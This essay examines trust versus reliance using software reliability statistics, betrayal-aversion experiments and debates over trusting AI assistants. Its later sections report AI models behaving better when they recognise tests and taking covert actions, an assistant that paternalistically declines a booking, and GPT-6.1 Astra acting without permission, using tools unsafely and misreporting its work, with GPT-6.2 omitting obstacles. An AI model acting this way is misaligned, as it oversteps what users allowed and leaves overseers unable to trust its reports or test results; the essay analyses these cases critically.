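They also have to decide what to tell her. Being trusted may do her less good if she can see that they doubt her, but pretending to be confident would be a kind of deception. Hieronymi thinks people who find the doubt reasonable may welcome the chance and try to earn the trust, while those who find it unreasonable may resent a high-handed attempt to build trust. A teenager who dented the car last month might be glad to hear that her parents are nervous but want to give her another chance, whereas one who has never had an accident could reasonably take offence.

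The parents can limit the risk by first lending her the car for a short drive to the shops in daylight, then using what they learn to decide whether to let her take it on the motorway. But they have to lend it to her once before they can know how she drives alone.

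## How trust differs from relying on software

Suppose A instead has a short script book her trip. The script takes a departure airport, a destination and two dates, searches a comparison site, and buys the cheapest fare. She is exposed to loss, because the script has her card details and she plans her four days around it working. Most philosophers would say that she relies on the script without trusting it. Engineers have methods for deciding whether such reliance is sensible, but some of these methods stop working when A relies on something that has discretion.

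### What a reliability figure means

The reliability of a program is the probability that it will do what its specification requires, for a stated period or number of uses, under stated conditions. The specification of A's script might be to buy the ticket with the lowest total price among those the site lists. Without a specification, nobody could say whether a run had failed. If the ticket with the lowest price is for a five o'clock flight from an airport ninety minutes away, and the script buys it, A may be annoyed, but the script has met its specification. One condition might be that the site keeps its present layout. If the site redesigns its pages and the script then buys nothing, the reliability figure wasn't wrong, because it didn't cover that case.

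The script is deterministic, so it gives the same output whenever it gets the same input in the same state. A request that triggers a mistake in the code once will trigger it every time. The probability of failure comes from uncertainty about which requests people will make, so it depends on how the script is used as well as on its code. Suppose the script goes wrong whenever a return flight lands after midnight. If one request in 500 involves such a flight, the failure rate is 1 in 500, but for someone whose return flights always land after midnight, it is close to 1.

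For the same reason, 3,000 runs of A's request for Lisbon in May would amount to a single test. Testers have to draw different requests at random, in roughly the same proportions as users will make them.

If the script fails on a fraction f of requests, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − f)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out any value of f that would make this chance less than 5 per cent. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − f) is close to −f when f is small, f is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the script fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests.

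A needs much less than this for one trip. By the earlier decision rule, she should go ahead if the probability of success is above 0.8. Fourteen clean tests are enough to support that, because at a success rate of 0.8 the chance of 14 in a row is only about 0.04 (0.8¹⁴). A travel agency that booked 1,000 trips a month would need more, because even at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 it would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one botched booking each month.

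After a single failure in testing, testers need more runs, about 4,750 in total, before they can again put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If the programmer corrects the fault, the earlier runs tested a different version of the program, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

All of this depends on the tests resembling real use. Suppose every fare in the 3,000 tests was in pounds, but one real request in fifty also returns a fare in euros, and the script compares the numbers without converting them. It will treat £95 as cheaper than €100, which is about £87. If it chooses wrongly in half of these cases, it fails once in 100 requests. That is ten times the rate the tests seemed to rule out, because their result applied only to requests with every fare in pounds.

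### Repeating an output and predicting one

Random behaviour does not by itself turn A's reliance on the script into trust, because a program can be random and still do exactly what its specification requires. Suppose the script chooses between equally cheap fares by tossing a virtual coin. Two runs with the same request may buy different tickets, but both will be the cheapest available, which is all A wanted.

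A trained neural network can give repeatable replies without being predictable on new requests. The model behind an AI assistant computes its replies from billions of numbers set during training. If engineers keep those numbers fixed, switch off random sampling and make the computer do the calculations in the same order, the same request will produce the same reply every time. In ordinary use, replies can vary because assistants often sample at random and machines can round numbers slightly differently. But even with perfect repetition, A can rely on it only for requests she has already made. If she adds that her mother is coming too, nobody can work out from the numbers which hotel the model will choose.

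A programmer can read the script's forty lines and see what it would do with any list of fares. The model's developers chose its data and training method, but they never wrote down what it should do with each request, and they couldn't check the model's billions of numbers against such a statement even if they had. They can still specify what ordinary code around the model should do, such as block any payment above £900, and testers could measure that code's reliability in the usual way. This would protect A's budget, but she still wouldn't know whether the hotel was any good.

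*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the philosophical debate, describes two approaches to justifying reliance on systems like this. Advocates of transparency want to reveal enough of the system's workings for people to form beliefs about its outputs. Computational reliabilists accept that the workings may stay opaque and look for other signs of reliability, such as technical robustness and fit with established scientific practice. Test statistics fit the reliabilist approach well, because the rule of three doesn't require anyone to understand the program. Testers still have to agree on what counts as a failure and make their tests resemble real use, and both are harder with an AI assistant than with A's script.

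### Discretion and behaviour under test

Suppose A asks an assistant for "a sensible trip to Lisbon for under £900", and two of her friends check 100 of its itineraries. One friend rejects 3 because they break the budget or get the dates wrong. The other rejects those 3 and 9 more that have dawn flights or hotels beside a motorway. The failure rate is 3 per cent or 12 per cent, depending on which friend is judging. Further tests would make each friend's figure more precise but wouldn't remove the difference between them.

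Developers could reduce the disagreement by adding rules about dawn flights and motorways. Each new rule moves a decision from the assistant's discretion into a specification. Baier's example of the sealed mailboxes suggests that a case will eventually arise that the rules don't cover, and the friends will then have to judge the assistant's choices much as they would judge B's.

Another problem is that a system may behave differently when it is being tested, as ordinary software can. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and to run their pollution controls fully only during the test. The clean results therefore showed only how the cars performed under test. Buyers had good reason to feel betrayed by the company, whose staff had written the instruction, but not by the engine software. An investigator who understood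 the code could have found the instruction in it.

A trained model may behave differently in tests even if nobody wrote an instruction telling it to. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported on attempts to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly in a test. The training cut the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert actions and that unawareness increased them, so they couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

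This kind of awareness weakens the statistics. Suppose an assistant passes all 3,000 tests, but it recognised 2,700 of them as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 300 are evidence about ordinary use, so the testers can put the failure rate below 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 1,000. If it recognised every test, even a million passes would be no evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time. A had the same problem when she watched B closely and couldn't tell whether he was conscientious or an opportunist.

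A model that behaves better under test is not necessarily trying to deceive anyone. It may have learned to be careful in situations that resemble those in which training rewarded care. The calculation is the same either way, because it depends only on whether behaviour in tests is a guide to behaviour in use. But the reason for the better behaviour affects whether we should compare the model to an opportunist or to a thermometer that reads correctly only in the laboratory.

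### Disappointment and betrayal

Philosophers usually distinguish trust from reliance by what a person may reasonably feel when things go wrong, rather than by how well she can predict what will happen. Baier's example was Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock and might have been disappointed, but not betrayed, if he had slept in. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hawley says that if a shelf gives way under a vase, the vase's owner may be disappointed, but it would be inappropriate for her to feel betrayed. Durán and Pozzi make the same point about cars. People may call a car trustworthy, but they can't sensibly demand an apology from it when it won't start on a cold morning.

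The test is whether the feeling is appropriate, not whether anybody has it. People do swear at printers, but on Hawley's account this is a mistake, however natural, because a printer has no commitments to break. Kant could be held to his commitments, but keeping his neighbours' clocks right was not one of them, so they had no claim on him. Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that machinery can be relied on but "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". On this distinction, A's script counts as machinery.

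According to Nguyen, Sanford Goldberg thinks that when a designed object such as a phone fails, the betrayal its owner feels is really directed at the company that made it. This fits the Volkswagen case very well. It would also fit A's script if its author had assured her that it could handle euros. It fits less well when an object fails through age or misuse, because the owner may feel just as let down and have nobody to blame.

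Hinchman's *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed* shows that disappointment and betrayal don't always go together, even between people. Suppose B books A's trip perfectly, but only because A's sister threatened to tell A about B's cousin's hotel. A gets what she trusted B to provide, yet he has betrayed her trust. In the opposite case, A wants to go to Lisbon for a music festival. B hears that the organisers have cancelled it, can't reach A before the fares go up, and decides not to book. A gets no trip, but B hasn't betrayed her trust.

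Hinchman contrasts faithful execution of a promise with rigid execution, in which someone does exactly what he promised even though this defeats the purpose both sides understood. A's script can only be rigid. It would have bought the ticket to the cancelled festival and still been working correctly, because it can fail only by departing from its specification. An assistant that noticed the cancellation and asked A what to do would at least be acting somewhat like B.

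On Hinchman's view, trust also gives A a different kind of reason to rely on someone. Her reason for relying on the script comes from its record. When she trusts B, she takes herself to have a reason that comes from his assurance and his responsiveness to her needs. She doesn't need positive evidence that he is reliable, as long as she would stop relying on him if she met evidence that he wasn't. The distinction is less sharp in practice, because most people install software without looking at test results and remove it when it causes problems. They still have no assurance from the program, though they may have one from the people selling it.

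Recovery from failure also differs. When the script has a fault, the programmer corrects it and the testers start counting again, without anyone having to reconcile with it. If B betrays A, the two may reconcile, which can involve an apology, an explanation and some willingness by A to forgive. Kelsall argues that if trust is a form of reliance, it can't explain how reconciliation leads people to trust again. A defender of the usual view could answer that reconciliation restores whatever turns reliance into trust, such as a belief in B's goodwill.

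### Trusting ropes, phones and the ground

Nguyen thinks philosophers have been too quick to deny that people can trust objects. He counts an unquestioning attitude as trust. Someone who trusts the pavement in this way is disposed to take for granted that it will hold her and to dismiss questions about whether it will. Strong evidence can overcome both dispositions, but weak evidence such as one uneven slab won't.

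This account allows for the middle ground between trust and distrust that Hawley thinks any theory needs. Nguyen trusts pavements, which he walks on while thinking about other things. He distrusts swampy ground and tests it at every step. He neither trusts nor distrusts an ordinary hiking path, and looks down when it gets bumpy.

His best example is a car accident in which another driver lost control and hit him head-on. Afterwards he relied on other drivers as much as before, and he would have said that his opinion of their goodwill and responsiveness hadn't changed. But he could no longer drive without constant suspicion. If he has described his own mind correctly, he lost something that neither a goodwill theory nor a responsiveness theory can account for. Gambetta might reply that his estimate of the danger had gone up without his admitting it. That is possible, though people who are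 afraid of flying often know how rarely planes crash.

Betrayal is the difficult part of the account. Nguyen collects reports from people who felt betrayed by the ground after an earthquake, and points out that people talk the same way about a failing memory or a shaking hand. He explains this by integration, which means that people let some things work as parts of themselves, feeding straight into what they think and do, and feel alienated when such a part fails. This is why a collapsed bookshelf only annoys him, as Hawley would expect, while a phone that scrolls at random or a car whose steering fails provokes a stronger reaction. Integration also explains why he would be furious with his university's payroll staff if they made a mistake, but wouldn't feel betrayed. They are agents with commitments to him, but he has never made them part of how he functions.

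Nguyen calls this alienation a type of betrayal, or at least something close to it, and the second description seems safer. Someone whose memory fails may be distressed and even angry, but she doesn't think her memory owes her an explanation, and nothing it did later could count as making amends. Nguyen accepts most of this. He says objects aren't open to moral criticism, and he presents his account as describing one form of trust alongside the forms that involve agents.

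Under Faulkner's distinction between predictive and affective trust, a person can trust software only predictively. She trusts her script in this sense if she relies on it and believes it will work, but if it fails she is entitled only to disappointment. Affective trust doesn't apply to a script, because a script can't be motivated by what it ought to do.

A person can have predictive trust without the unquestioning attitude. Consider a nervous climber who is hanging from a rope and believes, from what she has read, that modern ropes don't break in normal use. By Faulkner's definition she trusts the rope predictively, but she can't stop thinking about it, so by Nguyen's definition she doesn't trust it yet. The climbing coach Arno Ilgner has beginners climb just above their last anchor and jump off repeatedly, until falling bores them. The practice may add little to their belief that the rope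 will hold, but it lets them think about the climb.

The unquestioning attitude matters for software because it can persist after the evidence for it no longer applies. Suppose the script buys A the right ticket every time for half a year, and she stops opening the confirmations. Nguyen regards saving attention in this way as the purpose of the attitude, since nobody can check everything. Then the comparison site starts listing fares without baggage fees. The reliability figure no longer applies, but A is in the habit of not checking and may not find out about the fees until she is at the airport.

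### The price of being betrayed

If betrayal is worse than ordinary disappointment, people should demand better odds before they risk it. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) tested this in *Trust, risk and betrayal* with 145 students at a laboratory in Boston. In each version of the experiment, one player could take $10 for certain or take a chance on receiving $15 or $8. By the earlier decision rule, a risk-neutral player should take the chance if the probability of $15 was at least (10 − 8)/(15 − 8), or about 0.29.

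The versions differed in whether a person or a lottery decided the outcome. In the trust game, 31 players were each paired with a second player, who could either give them $15 each or keep $22 and leave the first player with $8. In the "decision problem", 25 players played a lottery with the same prizes and no second player. Another 29 played a "risky dictator game", in which a lottery decided the outcome but a second person still received $15 or $22. The experimenters included this last version to separate dislike of betrayal from dislike of ending up with less than somebody else.

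The experimenters asked each player how high the probability of getting $15 would have to be before he would take the chance instead of a certain $10. If the real probability, which they had not revealed, was at least that high, the player took the chance. Otherwise he received the $10. An honest answer is the best strategy because the answer can't change the real probability. A player who overstates his minimum gains nothing and risks missing a gamble he would have liked to take.

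In the trust game, 9 of the 31 second players chose to share equally, so the experimenters also set the chance of winning the lotteries at 0.29. The answers differed sharply:

| What settled the outcome | Average minimum probability | Median |
|---|---|---|
| A lottery, with no second person | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| A lottery that also paid a second person | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| The second person's choice | 0.54 | 0.50 |

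The difference between the trust game and each of the lotteries was statistically significant, while the difference between the two lotteries wasn't. Men, women, white players and players from minorities all demanded better odds from a person than from a lottery that paid the same amounts. Bohnet and Zeckhauser concluded that betrayal harms people beyond the money they lose.

Their formula gives a rough dollar estimate of this effect. If one player who cared only about average results had given the average answers, his minimum of 0.32 in the lottery would mean he valued the bad outcome at about $7.65, while his minimum of 0.54 in the trust game would mean he valued it at about $4.15. Losing money through another person's choice would then have felt about $3.50 worse than losing it by chance, in a game where the material loss was only $2.

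This is also a problem for the idea that trust is only an estimate of what the other person will do. Players in the trust game didn't have to estimate anything, since they only had to say which odds would be good enough. Gambetta can reply that his definition concerns the estimate and not this threshold, but he would then need something else to explain why people set the threshold higher for other people than for lotteries.

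### Rival explanations and later studies

Several things besides dislike of betrayal could raise the odds that players demand in the trust game. Bohnet and Zeckhauser mention that players may dislike giving up control to another person, or dislike having to judge a stranger's character and perhaps getting it wrong. They may also prefer not to put someone in an uncomfortable position or profit from a stranger's kindness. The players' answers alone don't show which of these reasons they had. The experimenters favour the betrayal explanation because in other experiments employers have paid to punish workers who took a high wage and then shirked. That fits resentment better than dislike of losing control, although someone could dislike both betrayal and losing control.

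The wording might also have affected the answers. Players were asked how large a number P would have to be in the lotteries, and in the trust game how likely they would need to be to meet a person who had chosen the fair option. Some may have taken the second question to be about how decently people ought to behave. The most common answer in the trust game was 0.75, which looks more like a standard for other people than a calculation about $15 and $8. If so, the experiment was partly measuring the normative expectation that Walker and Faulkner describe, which is different from a cost of betrayal.

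Different people took part in each version, so the averages can't show whether the players who most disliked the lottery would also have been the slowest to trust. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) note that people might take the same amount of risk on average in both situations even if their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. A person's dislike of gambling is separate from her dislike of betrayal, and measuring both would require her to face both situations.

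*Betrayal Aversion*, a larger study by Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, repeated the comparison in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, and again found that people generally demanded better odds when the risk came from another person rather than from chance. According to Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal*, players usually asked for odds of 30 to 40 per cent when the outcome depended on chance. In the United States, Switzerland and Brazil, the gap between those odds and the odds they wanted when it depended on a person was 10 to 20 per cent.

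Bohnet, Herrmann and Zeckhauser, in *The Elasticity of Trust*, compared Switzerland and the United States with Kuwait, Oman and the United Arab Emirates. They found that making betrayal less likely or less costly increased trust more in the two Western countries than in the three Gulf countries. Attitudes to risk and to betrayal both contributed to the difference. In terms of the earlier decision rule, a refund that halves A's possible loss may increase trust less in some places than in others, perhaps because it compensates A for the trip but not for being betrayed.

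Bohnet and Zeckhauser suggest that the law reflects the same attitude. A contract can exclude liability for accidental harm, but not for intentional harm. Software licences make heavy use of such exclusions, and A has probably agreed to several that leave her with no claim if a program loses her money by mistake.

### What a machine partner could show

The lotteries in these experiments drew marbles from a bowl. A new version could use machine partners as an intermediate case between the bowl and a person. Players could face either a script that follows a published rule or a trained model that chooses freely between the fair split and the selfish one, while the experimenters keep the real chance of a fair split at 0.29 throughout. Players would be treating the model like a lottery if they demanded a chance of about 0.32 before trusting it, and like a person if they demanded about 0.54.

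Someone would have to receive the $22, which complicates the design. A person gains $7 by betraying the first player, but a program has no use for the money. If the money went to the program's owner, players might feel betrayed by the owner, as Goldberg would predict. Experimenters could instead give it to a bystander who had no say in the program, as in the risky dictator game. Comparing the two arrangements would show how much of the players' reaction was about the people responsible for the program.

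Comparing the script with the model would help to separate the effect of discretion from that of personhood. If players demanded better odds from the model than from the script, although both were equally likely to split the money fairly, discretion alone would seem to make people more reluctant to rely on something, even where no person stood to gain. But the players might only be uneasy about a process they couldn't follow, so the experimenters would need another version using a lottery with hidden workings.

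Such results would bear on some of the philosophical disagreements more than on others. Faulkner's distinction implies fairly clearly that people who trust a machine only predictively should ask for the same odds from it as from a lottery. Nguyen's view would be harder to test, since nobody makes a program part of how they think and act in half an hour, so the players would need to have used the same assistant for months. Hawley's claim that it is inappropriate to feel betrayed by a shelf is compatible with any result, because people feeling betrayed by a shelf wouldn't show that it had promised them anything.

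## Whether an AI system can be trusted

A could also give her request to an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal without instructions for each step. She might give it her card details and ask for four days in Lisbon in May for no more than £900. Her script only had to find the cheapest fare, but the agent has to decide whether a five o'clock flight is acceptable and which hotel is worth the money. It has much of the discretion she gave B, and she could lose just as much. Philosophers disagree about whether she can trust it or only rely on it.

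### Competence and alignment

Manzini and colleagues argue that trust in what they call advanced AI assistants can be justified, though when they wrote in 2024 they thought no system yet had the capabilities they were describing. All six authors worked at Google, which makes the Gemini assistant, earns much of its money from advertising, and would benefit if people came to trust assistants. However, in much of the paper they warn that people may trust assistants too readily.

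When A uses an AI assistant, she may trust the assistant, its developer, or both. She may expect whichever she trusts to be competent and aligned, meaning that it fits her values and interests. An assistant is trustworthy if it is both competent and aligned, and Manzini and colleagues think this is possible only if its developer is both as well.

| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Can do what it is supposed to do | Fits the user's values and interests |
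| Developer | Can build an assistant with those capabilities | Has the competence, motives and commitments to build an aligned assistant |

In one of their examples, a user thinks of her assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit her, but its developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access. Suppose A's assistant passes over a hotel she would have liked at £80 a night and books a worse one at £105 because it pays the developer. She pays £75 more over three nights, but the dates are right and the total is below £900, so a test that only checked whether the assistant followed her instructions would find nothing wrong. Both the assistant and its developer are competent, but the assistant isn't aligned with A's interests because the developer had a motive for making it that way. B did much the same when he put A in his cousin's hotel, but he made the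 choice himself.

An assistant can also be misaligned by accident. Manzini and colleagues describe a medical assistant whose developer trained it on posts from a Reddit forum where non-experts discuss illness. Its advice sounds convincing but is unsafe. The developer may have wanted only to help patients but not known how. The table's last condition therefore covers both deliberate misalignment and incompetence, which need different remedies. A fine might stop a company from selling access to its users, but it wouldn't give an incompetent company the skill to align a model.

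Requiring developers to have good motives may be too strict. A developer might build an assistant that serves A very well only to avoid a regulator's fines. That assistant would fit A's interests as well as one from a developer who cared about her. Good motives matter more if the regulator stops checking, because the developer who only feared fines would then have no reason to keep serving A well.

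### What users can find out

Manzini and colleagues use "justified trust" in two senses, which match McLeod's distinction between trust that rests on good evidence and trust in someone who is trustworthy. They think the second ultimately matters, but users have to act on the evidence they have. If A has read several favourable reviews but the developer has hidden its deals with hotels, her trust is justified only in the first sense. If she trusts an honest, well-made assistant because she likes its voice, her trust is justified only in the second sense. Good evidence makes it reasonable for A to trust the assistant but doesn't oblige her to, so she may still prefer to book the trip herself.

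They want this evidence to come from three levels, starting with the design of the assistant. Developers should test assistants throughout development, monitor them after release, and study how people respond to them, since a friendly manner or exaggerated advertising can lead people to expect too much. Some friendliness may be useful. A child may practise calculus more willingly with a friendly AI tutor, which is fine as long as it doesn't mislead the child about what the tutor can do.

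The next level is the organisation. A developer can publish its principles, set up internal review bodies, and have people who didn't build the assistant look for faults. It should also make claims precise enough that outsiders could disprove them if they were false. For example, it could say "no payment affects the order in which we list hotels" instead of "we put travellers first", which is too vague to disprove.

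At the third level, regulators, auditors and professional bodies check what developers do and give users a way to seek redress. Manzini and colleagues think this is necessary because developers have commercial interests and sometimes good reasons for secrecy, and because AI lacks the settled standards of older industries. It can also be unclear who is responsible, since the company that built the travel app may not be the one that trained the model.

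The hotel example supports their case for outside checks. Testers might catch the bad medical advice by showing it to doctors, but they could look at hundreds of itineraries without finding out that hotels were paying for bookings. An auditor who could read the developer's contracts would be much more likely to find out.

### The category-error argument

Some philosophers think this account is wrong to list the assistant as something A could trust. Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that AI fits only accounts that treat trust as a prediction, and that those accounts describe reliance instead. Other accounts require the trustee to have feelings towards the trustor or to be responsible for what it does, and he thinks AI meets neither requirement. Thomas Metzinger served on the European Commission's expert group that wrote guidelines for trustworthy AI. In 2019 he publicly criticised the idea, arguing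 that only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy and that "trustworthy AI" is a marketing story.

Stamatiou and Karakonstantis, in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, make a similar argument using a navigation app that leads a tourist through a dangerous part of a city. They mention an American couple who sued Google after being attacked, injured and robbed on a route from Google Maps. They argue that trust requires the trustor to accept being vulnerable to the trustee, and the trustee to commit to acting as the trustor expects. An AI system, they say, can't be obliged to act in anyone's best interests, because it only performs set tasks on human instructions. They also find it absurd to suppose that someone could accept the risk of a machine betraying her.

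Parts of this argument are weak. The couple were plainly vulnerable to loss, whether or not an app could betray them. Few commitments oblige anyone to act in another person's best interests. If B promises to lend A his suitcase, he owes her only the suitcase. And an agent that chooses its own steps towards a goal does more than carry out set tasks. But these objections don't show that an AI system can make a commitment, and Stamatiou and Karakonstantis mainly argue that it can't.

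They also explain why people talk about trusting voice assistants anyway. The assistants do so many things that users can't easily say what they rely on them for. They are designed to be sociable, and they usually make flat assertions, so "turn left" sounds the same whether the information behind it is good or poor. If a pleasant voice and a confident manner lead people to experience their relationship with a machine as one of trust, that experience is poor evidence that trust is appropriate. This helps answer Manzini and colleagues, who argue in favour of speaking of trust on the grounds that people have this experience even when they know they are dealing with a machine.

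The argument depends on the claims that trust requires the trustee to have motives or commitments and that AI systems have none. Gambetta would reject the first claim, and Manzini and colleagues are inconsistent about the second. They write that AI systems lack the motives and commitments "that only full moral agents have", but later say only that assistants are not obviously the kind of thing that can have intentions. The later, more cautious claim is easier to defend, because dogs and small children have motives without being full moral agents. Showing that an AI system isn't one therefore doesn't show that it has no motives.

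### Replies that do without human motives

One reply is that people can trust an AI system in a derived sense, by trusting those who designed or tested it. Manzini and colleagues take this idea from Philip Nickel and his co-authors and from Ori Freiman. It works well for the paid-for hotels, since A would have good reason to feel betrayed by the company. It works less well when an assistant does something that nobody at the company wanted or foresaw. Trusting the company also doesn't help A choose between two of its assistants, unless she trusts it to tell her which is better.

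Another reply, from Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp, is that an AI system is trustworthy if it meets obligations that come from its function. A heart ought to pump blood, although it has no motives, and in a similar sense a travel assistant ought to arrange trips properly. This makes "trustworthy AI" meaningful without assuming that the machine has an inner life. But alarm clocks have functions too, so on this view a good alarm clock seems to be trustworthy, and the view no longer distinguishes trust from reliance, as Baier did with the example of Kant's neighbours.

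The hotel example poses another problem for their view. If the developer built the assistant to earn money from hotels, the assistant fulfils its function when it picks the hotel that pays. Simion and Kelp could say that its function depends on what the company tells its customers, or on why people keep using it. Either answer would correctly make the assistant untrustworthy, but the company's promises to its customers would also explain why it is untrustworthy.

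When Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that both natural and artificial agents can be trusted, she was thinking of artificial agents such as firms and government bodies, to which she was willing to ascribe wills in a generous sense. Her remark seems to leave the most room for trust in AI, but it doesn't settle whether an AI agent has a will in that sense. A firm has procedures that let it change what it does because customers depend on it. If an AI agent can also change what it does because people depend on it, the comparison with a firm is reasonable, but a firm also has people in it who can understand a complaint and make amends.

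### Uncertainty and confidence

Manzini and colleagues concede that trusting AI may be a category error if trust assumes that AI systems have inner states, motives and commitments. But they argue that trust always involves uncertainty, and that AI systems involve it too because they are complex, opaque and autonomous. They conclude that people can apply the concept of trust to AI by acknowledging this uncertainty.

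The weather in Lisbon is uncertain too. It is complex, A can't see how it works, and a storm could ruin her four days, but she doesn't trust it to stay dry in the way she trusts B. Even if all trust involves uncertainty, not everything uncertain can therefore be trusted. Manzini and colleagues could answer that the weather isn't autonomous, since it doesn't choose actions in pursuit of a goal. This is a better reason for treating an AI agent differently from the weather, but it depends on agency rather than uncertainty. They would still have to explain why agency without motives or commitments is enough for trust.

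They also say that an assistant can't truly betray anyone, and put "betrayed" in quotation marks when they describe one letting its user down. Yet their own account of trust includes vulnerability to betrayal. If both claims are right, A risks loss from the assistant but could be betrayed only by the people behind it.

Their distinction between trust and confidence raises a second problem. They prefer outside assurances to trust where people can't judge motives. A can't form true beliefs about an assistant's motives if it has none, and she knows little about the motives of its developer, whose commercial interests may conflict with hers. By their own reasoning, she should aim for confidence rather than trust in both the assistant and its developer.

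Much of their advice fits this conclusion. They say that evidence at the three levels would reduce the need for trust and increase users' confidence, and that documents can often largely replace direct trust in developers. They keep the word "trust" partly because no amount of evidence can give certainty about such complex systems. But the client in Graham's example can have confidence in her lawyer without being certain of winning.

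"Confidence" may therefore be the better word for what they hope users will have. But confidence requires rules and institutions that work, and they thought the AI field was still developing its practices by trial and error when they wrote. Without such rules and institutions, or good evidence about the developer, a user has little basis for confidence or trust.

### What alignment can stand in for

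In Manzini and colleagues' account of trust in AI, alignment takes the place of willingness. In a footnote, they say alignment covers both integrity, which is adherence to principles the trustor accepts, and benevolence, which requires the trustee's intentions and motivations to fit the trustor's. A developer can have both qualities, but if an assistant has no motives, it can't be benevolent in this sense. Its alignment can then only mean that its behaviour fits the user's values and interests.

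In this sense, alignment can take the place of willingness in an estimate theory such as Gambetta's, which requires only a disposition to act. It can also partly replace shared values. A couldn't trust her generous aunt with the booking because the aunt would have spent the money on a pilgrimage, and an aligned assistant wouldn't do that. But alignment can't replace goodwill, or the commitment that would entitle A to an apology.

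Alignment also covers more than willingness to do a particular task. The assistant that gives preference to hotels that pay for it is willing to book A's trip to Lisbon, but it misuses the choices she left to it. Another assistant could serve A's interests by refusing to do what she asked. Suppose it works out that she is saving for a flat and that this is her fourth trip of the year, so it doesn't book the trip. It may be right about her finances, but she didn't ask for financial advice. A needs an assistant that will do what she asks, and choose as she would want where her instructions leave a gap.

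An assistant's choices might also match A's interests only by luck. If no hotel in Lisbon pays the developer this year, the assistant may choose exactly the hotel she would have chosen. Its alignment can substitute for willingness only if the assistant would still act in her interests when a hotel does pay.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model whose competence had improved more than its willingness to keep within limits. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the company had planned to launch it in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision.

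Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a reprint of the Wall Street Journal's report, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But it did worse than its predecessor in two respects. It went ahead without asking for permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. It also wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done.

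Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and preventing "laziness", where it gives up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor and so, in one sense, more willing, but it resembled Baier's babysitter, who means well but goes beyond what was entrusted by painting the nursery purple.

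Suppose A's agent finds that the airline wants her passport number. A lazy agent would stop there. An agent that kept within its scope would ask her for the number. One like GPT-6.1 Astra might search her old emails for it, and A would see only that she had her tickets. If p is the probability that the agent books the trip, the third agent may have the highest p. Its p is lower if the agent must book the trip without doing anything A would have forbidden. Gambetta's definition gives the right answer only if the action whose probability A estimates includes her limits, and she can't list all of them beforehand.

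More capable models aren't consistently better or worse at staying within limits. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In October the company released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, which it said was more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to disclose obstacles honestly, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

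On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the company said it was investigating the causes.

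Such omissions make a favourable report less informative. Suppose an agent meets a serious obstacle in one booking in ten and leaves it out of its report 30 per cent of the time. Of 100 bookings, 93 will have reports that mention no obstacle, but in 3 of those, or about 3 per cent, the agent will have left one out. If it leaves out 60 per cent of obstacles, the share rises to 6 in 96, or about 6 per cent. A would need to check more of the agent's work herself, even if it was no worse at booking trips.

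OpenAI's decision is also evidence about the company's motives. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a heated battle with Anthropic for business customers, so holding back a more capable model was probably expensive. Like the shop's offer to take back socks, the decision is better evidence of good motives than a published principle, because a company that cared only about sales would be less likely to make it. But OpenAI ran the tests itself and set the standard the model had to meet.

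The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by two outside groups, Apollo Research and AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI itself tested whether the model respected warnings and whether it misled users, for example when its search tool was broken. In a later update, OpenAI warned that finding no failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

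### Evidence of willingness in an AI system

How to test whether an AI agent is willing depends on what willingness is. On Gambetta's account, testers only need to separate what the agent can do from what it will do. Suppose it picks the best hotel for the user in 95 of 100 requests when no hotel pays the developer. When worse hotels pay, it picks the best one in only 76 of the same requests, all of them among the original 95. The probability that it can choose well is 0.95, and the probability that it does so when it can is 76/95, or 0.8. The half-hearted B had the same figures, and as with B, teaching the agent to compare hotels wouldn't help much.

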